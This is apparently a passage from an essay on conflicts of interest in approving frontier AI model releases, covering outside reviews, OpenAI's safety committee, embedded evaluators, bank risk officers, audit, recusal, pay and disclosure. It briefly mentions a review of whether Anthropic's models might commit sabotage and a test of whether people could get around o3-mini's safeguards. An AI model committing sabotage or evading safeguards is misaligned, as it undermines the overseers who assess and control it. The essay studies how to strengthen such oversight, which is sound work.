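METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments. In October 2025 it reviewed a trial report on whether the company's models might commit sabotage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, though it found some of the arguments weaker than others. It had also commented on earlier drafts, so Anthropic could improve the report before publishing it.

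METR's 2026 review of the section on automated research was more critical, especially of the survey of 16 employees. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because there had been months of public use without trouble.

That evidence was available because the review came long after the release. If METR had reached the opposite conclusion, it could have embarrassed Anthropic and perhaps persuaded it to withdraw the model, but the model would already have been in use for months. No published review is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Still, staff who expect an outsider to read the survey questions may write better ones, and the trustees can use a critical review to question the executives.

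Two reviews that mostly agree with a company also provide little evidence of what would happen in a serious disagreement. The most useful test would be a case in which a reviewer thought a model was too dangerous and the executives wanted to release it.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, less than two weeks after Jan Leike resigned. Sam Altman was one of four directors on it. Jakub Pachocki, who had just replaced Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, also joined, along with the heads of several safety and security teams. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions as chief executive, and Pachocki the models his researchers built.

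The arrangement lasted less than four months. In September Altman left, and the committee became a group of outside directors led by Zico Kolter.

The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change if OpenAI met certain conditions. The committee now belongs to the Foundation, and Stokel-Walker reports that it can halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

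OpenAI's formal protections are stronger than Anthropic's. Zico Kolter's safety committee at OpenAI can stop a release itself, while Anthropic's trustees would have to act through directors. OpenAI's directors are also supposed to ignore profit when they decide about safety, which Anthropic's directors must balance against profit.

The committee's independence is less certain. Kolter sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the company's meetings without a vote. But many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for them "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

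The Foundation also owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at the company's $852 billion valuation. Its directors can't keep that money, but they can spend it on good causes. That could give them the same incentive to raise the company's value that Anthropic's founders have from their pledges.

Kolter's university post means his career doesn't depend on OpenAI, but he also co-founded Gray Swan AI, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. In early 2025, while Kolter was leading the committee, OpenAI used Gray Swan's testing arena to see whether people could get around the safeguards of its o3-mini model.

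Kolter's interest in Gray Swan could push him either way. The company does better when developers take testing seriously, but it also has a reason to stay on good terms with a large developer. Recusal would be enough for a decision about whether to hire Gray Swan. A release decision that relies on the company's results is harder to manage. If Kolter took part, he would be judging his own company's work, but if he recused himself, the committee would lose its chair and one of its strongest technical experts. Keeping Gray Swan out of the tests that matter most to a release would avoid that choice.

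The public also doesn't know whether the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever stopped a release or demanded changes, because its proceedings are confidential. Confidentiality may help the committee speak frankly to executives, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing whether the committee often forces changes or approves everything.

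OpenAI's conditions may not last, either. Fortune quotes a critic who would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement if the company's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as its employees, so they can watch a decision develop, while outside reviewers usually see a finished report. In his November essay, Amodei proposed that federal law require frontier developers to host embedded evaluators. He had already committed Anthropic to doing so voluntarily, and he writes that a White House accord on advanced AI has since recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

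An embedded evaluator could have seen the survey of 16 employees before anyone answered it. They could have suggested a lower option than "less than 50%", or asked why Anthropic was calling back only the people with worrying answers. That would have been far more useful than finding the same problems months later. They could also notice things that no report includes, such as an important test dropped because the team was behind schedule.

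Access alone doesn't let evaluators stop anything. They could warn the trustees or the public if their contracts allowed it. Amodei's wider proposal would let the government block some risky training, which would give an evaluator's warning more force. Until there is such a law, Anthropic's executives can go ahead despite an evaluator's warning.

#### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic's current program is voluntary, so the company decides whom to admit. The policy's conflict-of-interest rules cover reviewers of its Risk Reports. Neither those rules nor the requirement that the trust approve reviewers mentions embedded evaluators. This matters for Accenture, a consulting firm that has evaluators at Anthropic alongside METR and SecureBio. In December 2025, Accenture announced a large partnership with Anthropic to help businesses use Claude. It may do careful work, but it also earns money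 when its clients adopt Anthropic's models.

An experiment in India shows how much it can matter who chooses and pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 factories in Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

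The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. It is also easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than to check a judgment about a model's honesty. But a similar system could work for AI. Developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would choose the evaluators and decide when to replace them. A company could object to an evaluator who worked for a competitor but couldn't choose the one most favorable to it.

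Evaluators who stay for years may become too friendly with the people they watch, whoever pays them. Bank regulators also keep examiners inside large banks, and they rotate them to try to prevent this. If AI evaluators were rotated, they would lose some useful knowledge with each move, and few people can do the job well.

The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, already includes some independent assurance. Signatories must have qualified, independent outsiders test their most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for suitable evaluators and found none. They must also make someone, such as the head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board or another independent body that the company's risk process works. An RSO who runs that process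 would be a poor choice for that role. Companies choose their own evaluators, who can't veto a release.

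## Separating the roles, changing the pay and disclosing the stake

Directors, trustees and evaluators can correct a conflicted decision only if they spot the problem in time. A company can also reduce the conflict itself, by giving the sign-off to someone who doesn't build the models or by changing what the signer owns. Both changes have drawbacks, because the founders gained their knowledge and power through the same careers that gave them their shares.

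### An officer outside the research line

Large US banks already have to separate the person who judges risk from the people who take it. Under the Federal Reserve's *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets must have a chief risk officer with experience at large, complex financial firms. The officer oversees the limits on how much risk the bank takes, tests its controls, and reports directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The officer's pay must be consistent with assessing the bank's risks objectively.

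The committee must have no other function, meet at least every quarter and keep full records of its decisions. Its chair can't have worked for the bank in the past three years, and can't be a close relative of anyone who was an executive officer in that time. Anthropic's safety and risk committee could probably pass that test now. Jared Kaplan would have more trouble meeting the rules for a risk officer, because of his research role and his founder's stake.

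A frontier developer that copied the bank rule would remove its safety executive's role conflict. Some financial conflict could remain, because the rule doesn't ban a risk officer from owning the bank's shares. The safety executive would also have to ask researchers about things a research head already knows, and might have less power, because the rule gives a risk officer access to the board but no veto.

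Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, tested whether a bank's performance in the 2008 crisis depended on whom its chief risk officer reported to. Of the 85 large US banks with enough detail to study, seven had a chief risk officer who reported directly to the board in 2006, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The average bank's shares lost 26% between July 2007 and December 2008. After allowing for size, capital and other differences, banks whose officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than the rest, while those whose officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse.

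Giving the risk officer a seat on the executive board made no detectable difference to a bank's share returns. This is in tension with the studies that link a risk officer's rank to safer banks, and suggests that it matters who hears the officer's warnings. The estimates also imply that banks with a risk committee did better than banks without one only if the committee met more than six times a year. Committees met about four times a year on average, which is also the minimum the Federal Reserve now requires.

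These effects are large but come from only 13 banks, so a few unusual cases could have produced them. As with the studies of rank, a cautious board could explain the result, and the researchers had no good way to rule that out. They also had no separate category for officers who report to both the board and the chief executive, as the rule now requires. They measured losses to shareholders, while the worst harm from an AI model would fall on other people. Still, the result is in the direction one would expect if chief executives sometimes keep bad news from their boards. Aebi and colleagues warn that a strong risk officer may also lower a bank's returns in normal years.

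#### Risk officers and auditors at AI companies

Banks usually add a further check, internal audit, and call the whole arrangement the three lines of defense. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this arrangement to AI companies. The executives who run research and products create the risks and have to manage them day to day. A chief risk officer helps them and challenges their judgments. Internal auditors check everyone else's work and report to the board. The chief scientist is one of the executives whom the risk officer challenges, so someone who holds both posts has to challenge their own judgments.

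Schuett found no good study showing that the arrangement reduces risk, although most large listed companies use it. Critics of its record in banking say that risk officers can come to share the attitudes of the people they watch, and may not realize that they see only what those people choose to show them. An AI safety officer with no research team would face the same problem.

Internal auditors could partly compensate for an executive's conflict of interest. In Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), the risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit tells it how reliable that assessment is. Auditors could sit in on researchers' discussions of test results and question interpretations that seem too convenient. At Anthropic, an auditor might have told the directors about the one-sided rechecking in the company's staff survey.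 But senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors, and few people know both auditing and AI.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, suggest that auditors with little AI expertise could start by examining how a company approves releases, how staff raise concerns and who can override a safety control. This costs less than testing models, interferes less with launches and goes out of date more slowly. Auditors could find out whether the safety executive ignored biologists' advice, for example, without being trained in biology themselves. Such an audit can't establish that a model is safe. Tests that could come closer need scarce specialists and have to be repeated for each new model. The paper also recommends an in-house head of audit who can bring in outside specialists, an arrangement that limits how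 many people see sensitive information.

Internal audit doesn't change the signer's shares or research duties. It takes little power from the signer, since an auditor can alert the board but can't stop a launch.

### Second signatures and recusal

Anthropic already requires two people to approve its models, but both are founders with similar careers and nearly identical stakes. Suppose each of two signers would wrongly approve 30% of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both would approve only 9%. If each makes the mistake with probability *p* and the correlation between their mistakes is *r*, both make it with probability *p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*). With a correlation of 0.8, that is 26%, close to the 30% for one signer alone. Replacing one founder with someone who has no shares and no part in the research could therefore help a lot, even if the newcomer were no better at judging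 models.

Schuett advises against splitting responsibility for risk between executives, because each may leave it to the other. In this example, if sharing the decision made each signer careless enough to approve 55% of dangerous models, two independent signatures would be no safer than one careful signer's. Requiring each signer to write down their reasons before seeing the other's would reduce that danger. A second signature also blocks more safe models. If each signer refuses 10% of them independently, together they refuse 19%.

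Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, suits people with occasional conflicts. Zico Kolter, for example, would have a conflict if OpenAI considered hiring his testing company. Founders have shares at stake in every release, so they could not recuse themselves each time and still do their job.

If every founder at Anthropic had to step aside, the company would lose both of the people who approve its models. The executives below them work for the founders, and most also own shares. The board would lose Dario and Daniela Amodei, leaving at most five directors, some of whom may own shares. A strict rule against any financial interest might leave only the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no authority over individual releases.

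A company that wants recusal to work has to choose a substitute in advance and keep that person informed enough to take over. The founders could still explain the model and answer questions, as witnesses do in court. A rule that a research head steps aside only when the main evidence concerns a training method they invented would be narrower and easier to follow. It would deal with the worst cases of self-review but would not address the financial conflict.

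### Changing what the signer owns

A fixed salary works well for a newly hired safety officer, because the officer gains nothing directly when the share price rises. The officer may still come to see things the company's way. In the experiment on valuing a fictional company, agents on a fixed fee still favored their client. The salary would also have to be high, because the officer's colleagues would get shares worth millions. Fixed pay changes almost nothing for a founder, whose existing shares are worth far more than new pay.

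#### Deferral and clawback

Companies often make executives wait years for part of their pay, so that they bear some of the loss if problems appear later. This can backfire if resigning means losing the money, because people may stay and keep quiet about their concerns. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, quit over his fears about AI two months before he would have received his shares. He told the outlet that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Coxon accepted the loss, but a colleague with a family to support might have kept quiet until the shares arrived. Safety officers should therefore keep their deferred pay if they resign.

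A safety officer's pay should also be in cash. Suppose a company promises its safety officer $5 million in ten years if it is still solvent. The officer loses the money if a disaster ruins the company, but gets no more if a risky release doubles the company's value.

A clawback takes back money after something goes wrong. Aebi and colleagues note that nobody clawed back the bonuses at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers when the banks collapsed. When a catastrophe is unlikely, even a harsh clawback barely reduces the incentive to take the risk. In the hypothetical release described earlier, the executive gains $340 million on average, even with a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. Taking the executive's $280 million in cash after a catastrophe would reduce that average gain by only $280,000. To cancel the gain, the penalty would have to be about $340 billion, which nobody could pay.

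A clawback is more useful against misconduct that is easier to catch, such as hiding a failed test. If investigators would discover a hidden failure half the time, an executive with $1 billion subject to clawback would face an expected loss of $500 million from hiding one.

The table applies several changes to the same release. It ignores tax and assumes the catastrophe would cut share prices in general by 30%.

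| Change to the founder's holdings | Average result of approving the release |
| --- | --- |
| None | $340 million gain |
| Ten-year ban on selling | $340 million gain |
| Clawback of $280 million in cash after a catastrophe | $339.7 million gain |
| Blind trust that still holds the original shares | $340 million gain |
| Sale of 90% of the shares for cash | $34 million gain |
| Sale of all the shares for cash | No gain or loss |
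| Sale of all the shares, with the money put into a broad fund that excludes AI companies | $6 million loss |

#### Blind trusts

In a blind trust, a trustee manages someone's investments without telling them what it buys or sells. Politicians use these trusts so that they won't know which companies they own and can't favor them. But owners know what they put in, so a founder who hands 240 million Anthropic shares to a trustee still knows that a successful release will make the trust richer.

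A blind trust becomes blind only once the trustee has sold the original shares and bought something else. US ethics rules therefore treat a federal official as still having a financial interest in each original asset until the trustee reports that they have sold it or that it is worth less than $1,000. The lock-up prevents Anthropic's founders from selling most of their shares until at least May 2027, so a blind trust set up today would do very little for now.

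#### Selling the shares

Selling all their equity removes a founder's financial conflict but little of their power. A founder with $12 billion in other investments is still almost impossible to threaten, knows just as much about the models and keeps the respect of the staff. At Anthropic, they would also keep their vote among the seven founders. Putting the money into a broad fund could bring their interests closer to everyone else's, since they would lose money in a disaster that damaged the whole economy.

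Selling the shares doesn't resolve the role conflict, and it removes a useful reason to prevent accidents that would hurt the company but few other people. A founder in California who paid almost nothing for the shares would also owe about 37% in tax. The US government lets officials postpone the federal tax when they must sell shares to avoid a conflict, but it doesn't let company executives do the same. Founders could avoid much of the tax by giving shares to charity. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of theirs. If the charities sold those shares promptly, only a fifth of the founders' financial interest would remain.

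Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gave up his stake in Gray Swan AI under public pressure in 2024. He had played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while he was an investor in the testing company, which Zico Kolter co-founded. Goldman (2024) reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that critics said the bill would require companies to use auditing tools like those Gray Swan was developing. Gray Swan (2024) replied that its products would not serve the bill's audits, but announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He stayed on as an unpaid adviser. California's governor vetoed the bill two months later.

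Hendrycks has also taken only token pay from other AI companies. In November 2024 he said he had no equity in any company he advised, and that Scale AI, which labels training data, would pay him $12 a year, compared with $1 from Elon Musk's xAI. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a profile on a Singapore government website, still lists a $1 salary and no equity at xAI.

This removes nearly all of the financial incentive, but an adviser can still care about a company's success or want to keep the access that comes with the role. Forgoing the money is also much easier for an adviser than for an executive. Hendrycks had income from another job, and there is no public sign that he can stop xAI from releasing a model. A full-time safety officer needs a salary to live on, and a founder would have to give up a fortune.

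### Disclosing the stake

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure. This may be because an executive gives up far less by disclosing shares than by selling them. Disclosure lets the executive keep both the shares and the research job, and is supposed to help other people allow for the conflict.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested how disclosing a conflict of interest affects advice. They had 147 students play a game about the value of coins in six jars. Half the students were estimators, who saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, guessed its value, and earned more for accurate guesses. The others were advisers, who could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Each adviser wrote down a suggested value for an estimator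 to read.

The jars held $18.16 on average. Some advisers earned more if the estimator guessed the amount accurately. Others earned more if the estimator guessed too high, and in half of those cases a note under the suggestion disclosed this incentive.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
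| How far the advice exceeded the adviser's own estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Average guess by estimators | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of estimators' errors | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosure more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who saw the disclosure discounted the advice by about $2.50 more than those who didn't, but the advice had risen by $4, and the extra discounting could have been due to chance. Advisers earned more with disclosure and estimators earned less, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

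The coin jars were an awkward choice because people tend to underestimate what is in them, so inflated advice sometimes brought the estimators closer to the truth. With disclosure, the average guess was almost exactly right, even though individual guesses were further off. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, describes a second experiment that avoided this problem, in which 261 people estimated the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000. Those with a hidden conflict suggested $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand suggested $255,000. This time the listeners discounted the advice significantly.

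*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) gives two reasons why disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice more biased. Advisers exaggerate because they expect people to discount what they say, and they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

Other researchers have found that disclosure reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers had a reputation to protect, when listeners could punish bad advice, and when advisers worked under a strong norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying. Cain has a stake in the dispute because he is defending his own finding, but the objection fits a safety sign-off well. If an executive puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.01% and the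 true figure is 0.1%, the executive probably didn't lie, and nobody can show otherwise.

Competition may help too. Deck and Tracy (2020), in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar game with advisers who had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can make bias worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. But the public can't switch to a different Responsible Scaling Officer. Disclosure can also be unfair to honest people. In six experiments, Sah and Feiler (2020) found that people were more eager to replace an adviser who disclosed a conflict, even when they could see that the advice was good.

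More disclosure about the founders' shares in Anthropic would add little, since the size of their stakes is already public. The directors know that Kaplan and Amodei hold very valuable stakes, but they can't infer from this whether to double an estimate of the risk or multiply it by a hundred. It would be more useful to disclose which parts of a model's training the signers directed, and how much stock the people who wrote the risk assessment own. Reviewers could then look hardest at the sections where self-review was most likely. Everyone else would gain less, because a safety executive makes the decision to release a model, and the people affected can't protect themselves by discounting that decision as they could discount advice.

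### Three arrangements for one co-founder

A co-founder might lead research at a frontier developer, own a $20 billion stake in it and approve its models. When the hypothetical release is ready, this co-founder might honestly believe that the chance of catastrophe is 0.01% instead of 0.1%. The co-founder would then estimate the expected harm to other people at $3 billion instead of $30 billion, and the release would look like a good idea.

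#### Keep the role, with a board veto

The co-founder still approves models, but has to give the board two weeks' notice, and the board can say no. The company keeps all of the co-founder's knowledge, and the co-founder can still stop a launch, postpone a training run or move engineers to safety work, but both conflicts of interest remain.

The veto works only if the directors have a reason to doubt the figure of 0.01%. If the only report they see was written by the co-founder's staff, they will probably approve the release. An internal auditor or outside evaluator who reports directly to the directors could give them that reason. Requiring the board's approval would be safer than giving it a veto, because a busy or divided board would then delay the release instead of letting it through. This arrangement is the easiest to adopt, but it is the weakest if the directors are friends of the co-founder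 or own a lot of shares themselves.

#### Keep the stake, lose the vote

Under this arrangement, the co-founder keeps the shares and the research job, and a committee of outside directors approves model releases. The co-founder has to give up the power that creates the danger, which here is the decision about releases, along with any say in choosing the committee. Taking the votes from James Wilson's Genovo shares still left him in control of the research, which was where the danger lay in that case.

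The co-founder is now an adviser with a disclosed conflict, like the students with the coin jars. The directors might allow for the stake by doubling the estimate to 0.02%, but they would have to multiply it by almost seven before the release looked like a bad idea. They would do better to get written estimates from people with no stake before they hear from the co-founder.

The company also loses a safeguard. If the co-founder thinks a model is too dangerous and the directors disagree, the co-founder can argue but can't overrule them. Defenders of senior insiders want them in the job to handle that situation.

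#### Appoint an independent officer who can halt a release

The company hires an experienced researcher as its safety officer, on a fixed salary, with no shares and no part in building its models. The officer has a five-year term, a small testing team and guaranteed computing power. Only outside directors can dismiss the officer. The officer can halt training, internal use or a release for 30 days, after which the board decides.

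Neither of the co-founder's interests now affects the decision to halt. The officer still depends on the co-founder's team for information and may become too cautious, since nobody blames a safety officer for a product that never existed. The time limit keeps the cost of excess caution manageable. Suppose a month's delay costs $2 billion, a tenth of what the release is worth. Stopping the hypothetical release would save society about $11 billion on average. If the board made the right decision each time, the halts would be worth their cost if at least about 15% of them were justified.

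The co-founder should keep only the power to block a release. The shares and the research job mostly give the co-founder reasons to release a model, so they can do little harm if the co-founder's only formal power is to block one. A release would need approval from both the officer and the co-founder. This keeps most of what defenders value in a senior insider and removes the power that worries critics, which is to approve a release alone. However, more safe models would be delayed, and the officer would still need the co-founder's help to fix any problems.

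This arrangement offers the most protection of the three, provided that the officer is truly independent. The co-founder can't appoint the officer or choose the directors who do. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could make the appointment, but the policy, which leaves the choice of Responsible Scaling Officer to management, would have to change first.
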